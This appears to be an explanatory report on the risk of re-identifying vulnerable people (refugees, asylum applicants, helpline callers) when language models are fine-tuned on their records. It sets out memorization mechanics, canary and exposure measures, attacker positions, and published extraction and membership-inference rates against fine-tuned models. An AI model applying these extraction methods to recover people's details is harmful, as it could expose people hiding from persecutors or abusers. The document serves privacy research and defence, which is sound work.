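# Training AI models on the records of highly vulnerable people, and the risk that they can be identified

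## Whose records are at stake, and who would want to identify them?

Aid agencies, welfare services and researchers keep written records about people in danger: refugees, asylum applicants, children at risk at home, people sleeping on the street, callers to suicide lines. Many of these organisations now process text with large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A few have also trained models on the records themselves to improve the models' performance on a particular job. The worry is that a trained model can memorize details from individual records as well as learn general patterns, and that somebody could later extract those details.

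A leak of this kind would be an annoyance for most people in most datasets, but it could endanger the people in these records because someone may be looking for them. A hostile party is anyone who would use a person's identity or whereabouts to harm them, such as a persecuting state, an armed group, a trafficker or an abusive relative. Such a party only needs to link one record, or one passage of a model's output, to the person it concerns, which is known as re-identification. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a person is in the files.

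### The records and what identifies people in them

The records come in roughly three forms. Case files are the running notes of a social worker, lawyer or outreach worker on one person or family. Registration data are tables with a row for each person or household, which an agency uses to decide who gets rations, shelter or legal status. Interview transcripts hold, more or less word for word, what someone told an asylum officer, a researcher or a helpline.

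A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or registration number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as an age, home village or occupation, does so only in combination with other details. The examples below are invented, with direct identifiers in bold and quasi-identifiers in italics.

From a child-welfare case file:

> *14 March.* Home visit, family **no. 20-4417**. **Dana Whitlock** and her son (*age 7*) have moved to **Flat 3, 18 Alder Street**. He starts at *the primary school by the canal* on Monday. She asks that the father, *a long-distance driver*, not learn the new address.

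From a refugee registration table:

> **Reg. no. 7731-00482** | **Karim Adan Yusuf** | **phone 555 0142** | male, *born 1986* | *blacksmith* | from *Tessarin village* | *wife, five children, one in a wheelchair* | arrived *3 May* | **fingerprints on file**

From an asylum interview:

> I taught chemistry at *the only girls' school in our town*. *My brother ran the teachers' union.* Soldiers took him *in October, at his wedding*, and the same week I left with *my two daughters*.

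The asylum interview contains no direct identifier, but anyone from that town would recognise the speaker by the second sentence. Case files also expose people who never asked for help. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a study of how algorithms share out scarce services, used child-welfare notes that record exchanges with the family, doctors and lawyers, and that can serve as evidence in court. Registration data are the most compact of the three and the easiest to search. Asha Abdikadir Omar, who works for a peace organisation in Somalia, told the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data that her group collects names, ages, phone numbers and locations, and that "we do not always know how that information might be used".

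### What fine-tuning is

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data so that it does a particular task better. A large developer first trains a general model on an enormous quantity of text. What the model learns is stored in its weights, millions or billions of numbers that together determine how probable it rates each possible next word. To fine-tune the model, an organisation prepares examples that each pair an input, such as a case note, with the output it wants, such as a summary or risk category. A training program runs one example at a time through the model, measures how improbable the model rated the wanted output, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that output more probable. It usually goes through the whole set several times. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes fine-tuning in much the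 same way, as adjusting the model's internal parameters while still using the general knowledge from its first training, with some loss of flexibility on other tasks.

A popular form of fine-tuning, which takes relatively little computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. The adapter is often a small file, and anyone who has it and the public base model has the fine-tuned model.

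Prompting and retrieval also use records, but they don't change the model's weights. In prompting, a user pastes the record into the request. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the request. *Navigating Humanitarian AI* describes a retrieval prototype that Cole built for the Refugee Solidarity Network, a New York nonprofit. The prototype, a chatbot on asylum procedure in Turkey, drew on a public website of more than 120 questions and answers and used no asylum seekers' files.

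The distinction matters because an organisation can delete a prompt or a database entry but cannot easily remove one person's record from a model's weights. Every copy of the model also contains whatever training left in those weights.

### Who trains on such records, and what they hope to gain

The clearest documented case of fine-tuning on confidential conversations comes from Lebanon. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Embrace, which runs the country's only suicide-prevention helpline, on software to flag the callers at highest risk. The recordings stayed at the helpline, where a speech-recognition model transcribed them and a second program removed the names of people, places and organisations and other direct identifiers. The research team received only the redacted Arabic text. They used the adapter method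 to fine-tune several models to answer a yes-or-no question about each call, using 383 calls for which operators had recorded usable risk assessments.

Before fine-tuning, an Arabic-centred model found none of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set; afterwards it found 12. A general-purpose model working on English translations of the same calls went from 11 to 16, with 6 false alarms among the 42 other calls. With so few high-risk calls, finding one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by over five percentage points, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The researchers measured how well the models sort calls, but not whether the models retain anything callers told the operators.

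Breaking Ground, a New York nonprofit that sends outreach workers to people living on the street, wanted to measure whether the outreach moves clients towards housing, and most of the evidence is in the workers' notes. For *Optimal Causal Annotations*, Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025) recruited 12 social-work students to score a sample of notes on a scale from regression to a new home, then fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on those scores. Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the human scores on 379 held-out notes from 68% to 83%, after some neighbouring categories were merged. A model nearly twenty times larger reached 77% without this training. Without fine-tuning, both models tended to miss progress that the human readers saw. This is probably the best argument in the published cases for training on confidential records, because a bigger general model did not substitute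 for examples from the organisation's own files. The records are also unusually dense, with hundreds of thousands of notes on several hundred clients in the study cohort, or hundreds per person.

Child-welfare researchers have found a similar shortfall, but in the studies at hand they did not respond by fine-tuning. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on the case notes of a large Canadian agency. The models could help caseworkers follow themes through a case, but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the agency's goals for the family, especially in complicated cases. The paper attributes this to the professional discretion the task requires, which extra training may or may not supply. *The Accuracy Trap* prompted a locally run model with anonymised notes and the relevant goal. Prompting does not store the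 notes in the model's weights.

Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the British government has built a tool that summarises them to save officials reading time. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, and found that officials with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. The officials logged their own times. Specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing for government and parliament in a SOAS University of London series, reports that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was fully rolled out in April 2026. Alsherif works for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. One of the briefing's objections is that the Home Office has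 published no data protection impact assessment, a written analysis, made before data are used, of the risks to the people the data concern. Neither document mentions fine-tuning on transcripts. The risk to applicants comes from whoever handles the text as it passes through the system.

In aid work the uses are more scattered:

- **Transcription and translation.** KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform popular with aid agencies, already offers AI transcription, translation and analysis of recorded answers, as its founders Vinck and Pham, in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, explain.
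- **Matching.** An aid worker in Yemen, whom the researchers interviewed for the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), has AI build a spreadsheet template that finds duplicate entries in a list of aid recipients. The worker does not upload the list.
- **Prediction.** A local organisation in Afghanistan, in the same study, combines women's ages, education and numbers of dependents with their attendance history to predict who will drop out of training courses. It reports a 30% rise in completion.

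Some agencies fine-tune models on safer material. In *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala describe a unit of the Austrian Red Cross that uses a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT to summarise reports on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries. Several organisations they interviewed keep data on aid recipients out of external systems altogether. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy gives the example of an international organisation in Lebanon that fine-tuned an open model on security protocols, response procedures and specialist vocabulary, and runs it entirely offline. None of these are personal records, but the assistant accepts files from staff and tracks their interactions "for continuous learning". If a colleague uploads a case file, it is not clear that the file would stay out of later training.

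### How common fine-tuning is

Fine-tuning a model on personal records is much rarer than pasting text into a chatbot. The best available numbers come from two surveys of aid workers by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, and the nonprofit Data Friendly Space. Of the 2,539 respondents in May and June 2025, 93% had used AI tools at work, 69% used commercial products such as ChatGPT, and 22% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The follow-up, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), drew 1,729 responses in January 2026. By then, 95.3% had used AI for work, and 67.8% of those using AI in their work relied on commercial tools. The share reporting a formal policy had barely changed, at 23.3%. Only 13% of staff at local organisations reported one, though they are the heaviest daily users and often hold the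 most sensitive lists.

Neither survey gives a figure for fine-tuning. In the January survey, fewer than 10% of respondents use AI for technical work such as coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. That is a rough upper limit, since training on case records could only be a small part of such work. Respondents volunteered, largely through the two organisations' own networks, so the surveys probably overstate how much the average aid worker uses AI. Neither survey directly covers what people paste into AI tools.

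The two practices also overlap. When somebody pastes a record into a commercial chatbot, the provider receives it, and whether the provider may later train on it depends on the type of account and its terms. An organisation without a policy may therefore be contributing training data without having decided to. Cole lists fine-tuning among the later uses of chatbot conversations that make informed consent hard to obtain.

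### What has happened without any model

The worst known exposures of highly vulnerable people's records are the best guide to what hostile parties might do with a language model, though none of them involved one.

**Rohingya refugees.** Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, jointly registered the Rohingya who had fled Myanmar. In June 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar's government the details of at least 830,000 of them, including biometric data, so that it could assess who might return. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed about registration, 23 said UNHCR staff had not mentioned this use. It also spoke to 21 refugees who learned their data had been shared only when they heard that Myanmar had cleared them for return. All 21 went into hiding in other camps. Human Rights Watch knew of no refugees whom Bangladesh had forced to return.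 UNHCR disputed the account, saying its staff had explained the purposes and asked for consent.

When the Taliban took Afghanistan in August 2021, they captured handheld devices that American forces had used to record fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, The Intercept reported that month. There is no reliable public count of the people affected. MIT Technology Review reported that a related database, the pay system for the Afghan army and police, held about half a million records, including details of the tribal elders who had vouched for recruits. A former commander later told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had taken his fingerprints and scanned his irises while they held him in Kandahar. It is unclear whether they were comparing him against captured data. In 2022, German security researchers who had bought similar devices on eBay found 2,632 people's data on one of them.

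Intruders broke into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people whom the International Committee of the Red Cross and national societies were helping to reconnect with relatives. They included families separated by war or migration, missing people and detainees. The Committee discovered the intrusion on 18 January 2022 and dated it to 9 November 2021. The programme had been reuniting about 12 people a day with their families, and the Committee had to take its tracing systems offline. It has not reported finding the data published or for sale, and nobody has publicly established who the intruders were.

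**Afghan applicants to Britain.** In February 2022 a British defence official emailed a spreadsheet that contained far more data than he realised. It covered about 18,700 Afghans who had applied for relocation on the basis of their work with British forces, and for many of them it included family members' details. The Ministry of Defence found out in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook. It obtained a court order that kept the leak secret until July 2025, and in the meantime it set up a covert relocation scheme. The consequences are disputed. A government-commissioned review by Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official, concluded that the Taliban were unlikely to target someone solely because they were in the spreadsheet. In a survey that the charity Refugee Legal Support and university researchers submitted to a parliamentary inquiry, 49 Afghans reported that a relative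 or colleague had died in killings they connected with the leak. These are self-reports, and former allies of Britain were in danger regardless of the leak, so neither finding disproves the other.

The same thing routinely happens on a smaller scale. The Centre for Humanitarian Data reports that in the Central African Republic some aid workers travel long distances with paper lists of recipients, which armed men could confiscate at a checkpoint, and in Sudan mutual-aid groups are under pressure to share the information they collect.

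There is no well-documented public case of a hostile party recovering such a person's details from a trained model. This is only weak reassurance, because few organisations have trained models on these records, and a party that can get the list itself more easily has little reason to attack a model. Victims would also be unable to tell which source had exposed them. The British ministry took eighteen months to learn of a leaked spreadsheet, and the theft of a model could go unnoticed for longer. Still, a spreadsheet contains every name, correctly, while a model reveals at best fragments mixed with invented details. How much a model adds to the danger depends a great deal on whether it is sent to places the original records would never go.

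### Where an attacker might stand

How much a hostile party can get out of a model depends on the party's access to it. The party may attempt extraction, which means recovering training data by querying or inspecting the model, or membership inference, which means judging from the model's behaviour whether a given record or person was in the training data. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit.

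| Position | Who might hold it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | Anyone with a login to the tool, or with a borrowed one | The attacker can ask questions and read replies, but must guess which details are real. The operator can log and limit the queries. |
| Answers with token probabilities | A software developer with programming access to the model | The attacker also sees how probable the model rated each token, which helps to separate retained details from invented ones and makes membership inference easier. |
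| Possession of the weights | A partner organisation, a thief, a soldier who seizes a laptop, anyone at all if the developer publishes the model | The attacker can query without limit or log, and can compare the model with its public base version. Nobody can recall the copy. |
| Insider access | A caseworker, interpreter, contractor or system administrator, acting freely or under threat | The insider may reach the training records, the interim copies of the model and the logs of what colleagues typed. The model may then be beside the point. |
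| Legal compulsion | A government with authority over the agency, its staff or its technology supplier | The state can demand the records, the model or the logs, and may forbid the agency to tell the people concerned. |

Most published measurements of leakage cover the first three positions, and the rates differ greatly among them. Most of the disclosures above fall under the last three, if "weights" means any copy that leaves its owner's control.

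Background knowledge matters for all five. A stranger who reads that a chemistry teacher fled with two daughters learns little, but an officer from her town learns who she is and that she has applied for asylum. An abusive former husband could find a woman by confirming that her file was among a particular shelter's records, even if the model gives no address. An experiment in which an outsider tries to recover names from a model will understate what these people could do.

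Where a model runs also affects which row it belongs in. An agency that uses a commercial service keeps the weights out of the local militia's reach, but it sends its records to a company that a foreign court can order to hand them over. An agency that runs its own model offline, like the one in Lebanon, doesn't send records to a company, but it keeps the weights on a machine in its office that raiders could seize. Which is safer depends on who is looking for the people in the records.

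## How does a person's data end up inside a fine-tuned model?

An attacker can extract from a model only what training stored in its weights. The changes to the weights that let the model imitate how caseworkers write and decide can also store what a caseworker wrote about a particular client.

### From a case note to a change in the weights

A program called a tokenizer first splits each note into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rare names fall into pieces, because the tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary. Take an invented sentence from a registration interview:

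> The blacksmith from Tessarin gave his name as Ozvar.

"Gave", "his" and "name" would each be one token, and "Ozvar" might become "Oz" and "var". At every position the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given everything to the left. The training program looks up the probability of the token that actually follows and combines these figures into a single number, the loss:

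$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and T for the number of tokens. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a token with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2. The program then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

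$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step. In practice, the program averages the loss over a small batch of notes before each step. A pass is one run through the whole dataset.

Most words in a note barely change the model's weights during fine-tuning, because the model could already predict them. Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. A word with a probability of 90% gets about a tenth of the push that a nearly impossible name gets. Much of the push therefore goes to tokens that can't be predicted from context, such as surnames, phone numbers and house numbers.

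The table shows how this might go for Ozvar. The figures are illustrative, not measurements.

| Passes over the note | Probability of "Oz" after "gave his name as" | Probability of "var" after "Oz" | Most probable first token | Loss summed over the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | "Ahmed" (4%) | 13.8 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 20% | "Ahmed" (4%) | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5% | 80% | "Oz" | 3.2 |
| 6 | 40% | 98% | "Oz" | 0.9 |

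By the third pass through the training data, "Oz" is more probable than "Ahmed", and the rest of the name follows almost automatically. The name is now the most probable continuation of a run of words that occurs in only one record, though it may not have become much more probable elsewhere. Someone who knows that Tessarin had one blacksmith already knows most of those words and could use them to prompt the model for the name.

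### Memorized, learned or guessed

A model can produce a correct detail about a real person for three reasons. It may have memorized the detail, retaining something from a particular training example beyond the general patterns in the data. It may have generalized from many records, for instance by learning that people from one district mostly arrived in May. Or the original model may have been able to guess the detail before fine-tuning, as with a common first name or the nearest large city.

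Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, drew the line with a thought experiment in which somebody trains the model twice, with and without the record in question:

$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with the record}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without it}]$$

If the model names Ozvar 39% of the time after training on his record and almost never without it, nearly all of those 39 points are memorization. If it gives his nearest city correctly 35% of the time with the record and 33% without, only two points are memorization. Feldman's definition concerns the labels that a classifier assigns, but it is easy to apply to the next token in a text.

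Retraining a model without each record in turn would cost far too much, so researchers often use the model as it was before fine-tuning as a stand-in for one trained without the record. This comparison can change the conclusion. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on names in German hospital records, giving it the text before each name and the name's first letter. The fine-tuned model reproduced 48 names, but the original model had reproduced 83, so the result does not show that fine-tuning leaked names.

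Many such successes depend on cues in the surrounding text. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, checked recovered email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages and found that the prompt had usually revealed most of the answer. An email address often contains its owner's name, and a phone number may differ from a nearby fax number by one digit. When they used only prompts without such cues, recovery fell to nearly zero. However, their models had trained only on huge web collections, where each address is a tiny share of the text, so the result may not hold for a model that goes through a few hundred case notes several times. To isolate what fine-tuning adds, Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, put invented personal details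 into medical and legal conversations, so that the original model could not already contain them.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original removes what the original could already guess, but not the general patterns that fine-tuning legitimately taught, such as which surnames are common in one hospital's region. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by splitting the records at random into halves and training one model on each. Patterns that both halves support raise the probability under both models, so they cancel out when the two are compared, leaving the effect of the particular records. A single pair of models gives a noisy estimate, but on average it equals the with-and-without difference in log-probabilities.

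### Canaries and exposure

Researchers can avoid the guessing problem by planting something unguessable. A canary is an invented record that they add to the training data to test whether the model memorizes it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used canaries such as a sentence ending in a random nine-digit number, and proposed a measure called exposure. They list every value the canary could have taken, sort the list by how probable the trained model rates each value, and note the rank of the one they really planted:

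$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the canary})$$

Suppose the canary is an invented registration code, one of 1,024 possible codes. If the model has retained nothing, the planted code will typically rank near the middle of the list, around 512, for an exposure of 10 − 9 = 1 bit. At rank 32 the exposure is 10 − 5 = 5 bits, and at rank 1 it is 10 − 0 = 10 bits, the maximum. Each additional bit halves the number of codes someone with access to the model would have to try.

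Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on 5 megabytes of financial news into which they had inserted one random nine-digit number. The trained model rated that number the most likely of the billion possible ones. This changed how researchers thought about the problem, because it showed that a model with about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text, can still memorize a number that doesn't help it predict the rest.

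The maximum exposure score depends on the number of candidates. It is about 30 bits for a nine-digit number, but only 6 bits in the experiments of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who ranked each real detail against up to 63 others of the same type. A score of 6 therefore means complete memorization in their experiments but only a modest signal for a nine-digit number. A top rank doesn't mean that the model will output the secret. In one of the 2018 experiments, the most probable first digit was 0, although the top-ranked canary began with 2.

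Other tests of the same model may disagree with exposure or with one another. In the 2026 study *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, researchers planted canaries in a 7-billion-parameter model, trained it further on data without them, and found that three tests could give conflicting results. A single reassuring score is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized its training data.

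### Why unusual records are the ones that stick

Feldman's paper set out to explain why classifiers often fit their training examples almost perfectly, including mislabelled ones, and still do well on new data. He starts from the observation that real data contain a few large subgroups and many small ones, often with a single example each.

A record that is the only one of its kind among n training records may come from a rare subgroup that makes up about one in n of the population, or it may be a one-off that will never recur. Memorizing it helps only if similar cases turn up when the model is used, and one example is not enough to tell whether they will. A training method that discards such records loses accuracy on the rare subgroups, so a method that comes close to the best possible accuracy has to memorize the one-offs as well. In Feldman's example, with 50,000 records drawn from 50,000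 subgroups of very unequal size, about 17% of records are the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them adds about 7 percentage points of error.

One such record belongs to the asylum applicant who taught chemistry at her town's only girls' school. A model may learn from hundreds of other transcripts how people describe a journey or an arrest, but none of them helps it predict her particular combination of facts. Training can therefore lower the loss on the sentences containing those facts only by storing them.

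The scope of this theory is less certain. Feldman proved his result for memorizing labels, and memorizing a phone number does not make a risk score more accurate. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) accepts that memorization is necessary in the settings theorists study, but finds it unclear whether this extends to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. If that is right, some memorization of unusual people's records is useful.

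Feldman calculated that halving the permitted memorization raises error by about 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 examples and by about 3.5 points for a similar group with 10,000. Members of small minorities, whom a hostile party could most easily pick out, are also the people for whom the model would work worst if training protected them.

Newer experiments confirm the pattern for fine-tuned language models. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 synthetic job applications in which a small share asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random figure that appeared nowhere in the file. When that share was 1%, or 20 applications, the model memorized the numbers far more strongly than when it trained on those 20 alone. This is rather surprising, because the 1,980 ordinary files might be expected to dilute them.

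The cause was the usual rule for ending training. Developers keep some records out of the training set, watch the loss on them, and stop when it no longer falls. With the 20 files alone there was nothing general to learn, so training stopped after one pass. In the mixture, the ordinary files kept the held-out loss falling for several more passes, so the model also trained on the 20 files several more times. At shares of 5 to 10%, the effect disappeared.

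Favourite numbers are an extreme case, since nothing in the file could predict them. But the same study found similar behaviour with names, phone numbers and addresses in real student essays, and a registration list with a handful of families from one persecuted minority has much the same structure. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports that membership inference on medical models can be almost perfect for individual patients while its average success is close to chance, and that underrepresented groups are more exposed. An average over the whole dataset is therefore a poor measure of the risk to its most unusual members.

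### Passes, repetition and size

**Number of passes.** Memorization begins early. In one of the 2018 experiments, the canary's exposure was 3 bits after one pass and 8 after three. It stopped rising after the tenth pass, where the held-out loss was lowest. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' runs, however, memorization kept rising until roughly ten times as many passes as it took to reach the lowest held-out loss. The results may differ partly because the 2018 canary already ranked first by the tenth pass, so its exposure could rise little further. In both studies, stopping at the lowest held-out loss did not eliminate memorization, although in the newer one it prevented much of it.

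**Learning rate and amount of data.** Models trained with higher learning rates retained more of each example, even when they reached the same training loss. Models trained on smaller datasets also retained more, because each record gets a bigger share of the updates. This matters for crisis lines and small charities, whose datasets often contain a few hundred examples, as the Lebanese helpline's did.

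Repetition can make a model more likely to memorize data. Carlini and colleagues found that a translation model fully memorized a canary after four insertions. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model retained medical records much better when the researchers had copied them tenfold. But in the German hospital data, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness to the task matter more than its frequency.

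Removing duplicate files would not help much with outreach or child-welfare notes, because many different notes on one client can repeat their name, habits and usual places.

**Model size.** Earlier work found that larger models memorize more, but newer results are mixed. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models well past the point of lowest held-out loss, larger models memorized more. At that point, however, the pattern was inconsistent and depended on the learning rate. Most of those comparisons involved models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Szep and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that larger models reproduced more names even before fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number in models of 8 billion parameters or more. Choosing a smaller model is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

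### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. The most common adapter method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, trains a compact correction to them instead. For a table of weights W₀ with d rows and k columns, it uses

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α scales the correction. The rank, r, is small. With d and k both 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers where full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million, or 1 in 256. It seems plausible that there is less room in them for individual records.

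In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers, generated 1,000 samples from each model and ran a plagiarism detector over them. When the training data contained 20 copies of each paper, more than half of the samples from a fully fine-tuned model paraphrased the training text. With LoRA, the rate stayed near zero at every model size and number of copies tested.

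That test detects long passages in freely generated text, and it could easily miss a phone number that appears only after the right lead-in. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports a test closer to the humanitarian case. After 20 passes over a list pairing names with ID numbers, LoRA had not prevented memorization, and the results resembled those of full fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that adapters did well on student essays, but on medical cases they suppressed memorization only by losing most of what fine-tuning had gained. Szep and colleagues used adapters throughout and still recovered names. Raising the adapters' rank eightfold left the total number of recoveries unchanged but spread them over more people.

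Adapters are worth using because they take little compute to train, usually reduce accuracy only slightly, and seem to curb the copying of whole passages. But the evidence doesn't justify relying on them to keep a short identifier out of the weights, which matters most for a registration list.

### Details in the input and details in the output

When an organisation trains a model on whole notes, every name in them is something the model must learn to predict. Training on pairs of inputs and wanted outputs works differently. As Furukawa and Oprea set out, the loss then covers only the response r, given the instruction i and any context c:

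$$L(\theta) = -\log f_\theta(r \mid c, i)$$

When a model is trained to assign a risk category to a case note, no part of the loss rewards it for predicting the client's name, so one would expect much less memorization. Wang and Li cite earlier work in which summarizing and dialogue led to far more memorization than classification. A summary repeats details from the file, while a yes-or-no answer about a helpline call contains none.

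Training a model to produce only the answer gives partial protection, because the whole note still influences that answer, and a name in the note can become tied to it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attached an invented identifier to each of a set of real medical cases and trained models to produce only the diagnosis. They then gave the models the identifiers without the cases. The models favoured the correct diagnosis more for patients in the training data than for others, so they must have stored a link between identifier and illness. For a person in hiding, a link between a file number and "domestic violence" or "political activity" could be as damaging as an address.

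Whether such links form depends partly on whether the model can learn to work out the answer from the input. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model to give a number that a hidden rule calculated from an applicant's file. When the rule was easy, the model learned it and memorized almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to learn, the model tied each number to the applicant's name and ID. By the same logic, a model may be more likely to memorize clients if it is trained on judgements that the notes don't explain, such as child-welfare workers' discretionary decisions. Nobody appears to have tested this on real case files.

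Szep and colleagues tested whether a model memorizes names that appear only in its training inputs. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, with the follow-up plan as the output. Fine-tuning markedly raised the probabilities the model gave to the names of patients and other people in the summaries. When given the preceding text and the first letter, the fine-tuned model reproduced names 91 times, compared with 25 for the original. Both totals came from 15 distinct names, so the model repeated the same few people's names more often but did not expose additional ones. Some of the increase may also come from learning how hospital letters usually read, because the study compared the model with the original and not with one trained on other patients' summaries. An agency should not assume that a model retains nothing from its training inputs,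 but the effect is smaller and less certain than memorization of the text the model is trained to produce.

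## How much can an outsider extract from a fine-tuned model?

A model can retain a detail that nobody manages to extract. Researchers who plant a canary, a made-up detail added to the training data, know what they planted and can check how the model ranks it. An outsider doesn't know the detail, so they have to get the model to produce it and then recognise it among the wrong ones. Published success rates range from almost zero to 70%, largely because the experiments give the outsider very different amounts of help.

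### Any name, or one person's details

In untargeted extraction, the attacker wants anyone's personal details from the training data. In targeted reconstruction, the attacker wants a particular detail about a known person. Furukawa and Oprea treat the target as a pair, an identifier such as a name and the detail that belongs to it, and count only the correct pairing as a success. If a model prints a real client's phone number beside another client's name, that is a success only for an untargeted attacker.

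Untargeted extraction suits a hostile party looking for members of a group rather than a particular person. If an agency trains a model only on asylum interviews, every real name extracted from it identifies an applicant, even without other details. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, make the same point about notes on cancer patients, where a leaked name discloses the illness. A trafficker might also be satisfied with any name the model reveals.

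An abusive former husband looking for his ex-wife needs a town, a phone number or the name of a shelter. A security service looking for one dissident is in much the same position. Both need targeted reconstruction, because a thousand strangers' names would not help them.

Some hostile parties already have a set of possible names. A government may have a population register, and a militia may know the families in a village. If they also have a record with the name removed, they could use the model to pick the right name from the set, an attack that Lukas and colleagues call inference. This is much easier than getting the model to produce the name unaided, because the model only has to rank the right name above the others.

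### The early experiments

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) was one of the first studies of this kind of leak. The researchers trained BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words, on hospital notes and tested whether it could link any of 46,520 patients to their conditions. They found only weak evidence of memorization. Where the model did seem to connect patients with illnesses, it may have retained facts about individuals or only learned how common each illness was. The researchers also trained a version on notes with extra patient names inserted. About 60% of the sentences it generated contained a name, but not necessarily one from the hospital's records.

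This is only mild reassurance about current models. BERT does not write text from left to right, so the researchers needed a workaround to get sentences out of it, whereas a chatbot writes whole passages on request. Lukas and colleagues also point out that organisations mostly use models like BERT to classify text, behind interfaces that disclose little.

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the collapsed energy firm Enron, and online reviews of health care providers. They trained the models on whole documents, including the names. The judgments are probably the closest thing in this literature to asylum files, because they describe in detail what states did to named people, although the court publishes them.

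For the untargeted test, the researchers sent each model 15,000 requests with no lead-in text and collected about 4 million tokens. They discarded every name that the original GPT-2 also produced in a larger sample. The version with 774 million parameters produced 23% of the names in the judgments, and 30% of the names it produced were real. The smallest version produced 9% of the names in the judgments. The 774-million-parameter version produced 7% of the names in the emails and 14% of those in the reviews.

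The names a model produces most readily are the most likely to be real, so an attacker who stops early gets a higher proportion of real names. About half of the names were real after half a million tokens, but the share fell to 30% as the sample grew. Models of different sizes also produce many of the same names. The 774-million-parameter version produced 1,231 of the 1,474 names that came out of the smallest version, so an agency would do little to protect those people by choosing a different size of model.

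In the other two tests, the attacker had a sentence from the training data with the name removed. Without a list of candidates, the 774-million-parameter model's first answer was right for 18% of the gaps in the judgments, 13% in the emails and 2% in the reviews. An older method, which used only the text before the gap, got 6% on the judgments. Given 100 candidate names, one of them correct, the 774-million-parameter model picked the right one 70% of the time for the judgments, 50% for the emails and 28% for the reviews. With 500 candidates, it was still right 51% of the time for the judgments. The researchers think the judgments and emails leaked more because they repeat names in similar sentences. Case files and interview records tend to do the same.

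These high rates come from the least protected kind of training. An agency that fine-tuned a model on raw case notes would be training it in much the same way, but most current fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs.

### Invented patients and clients

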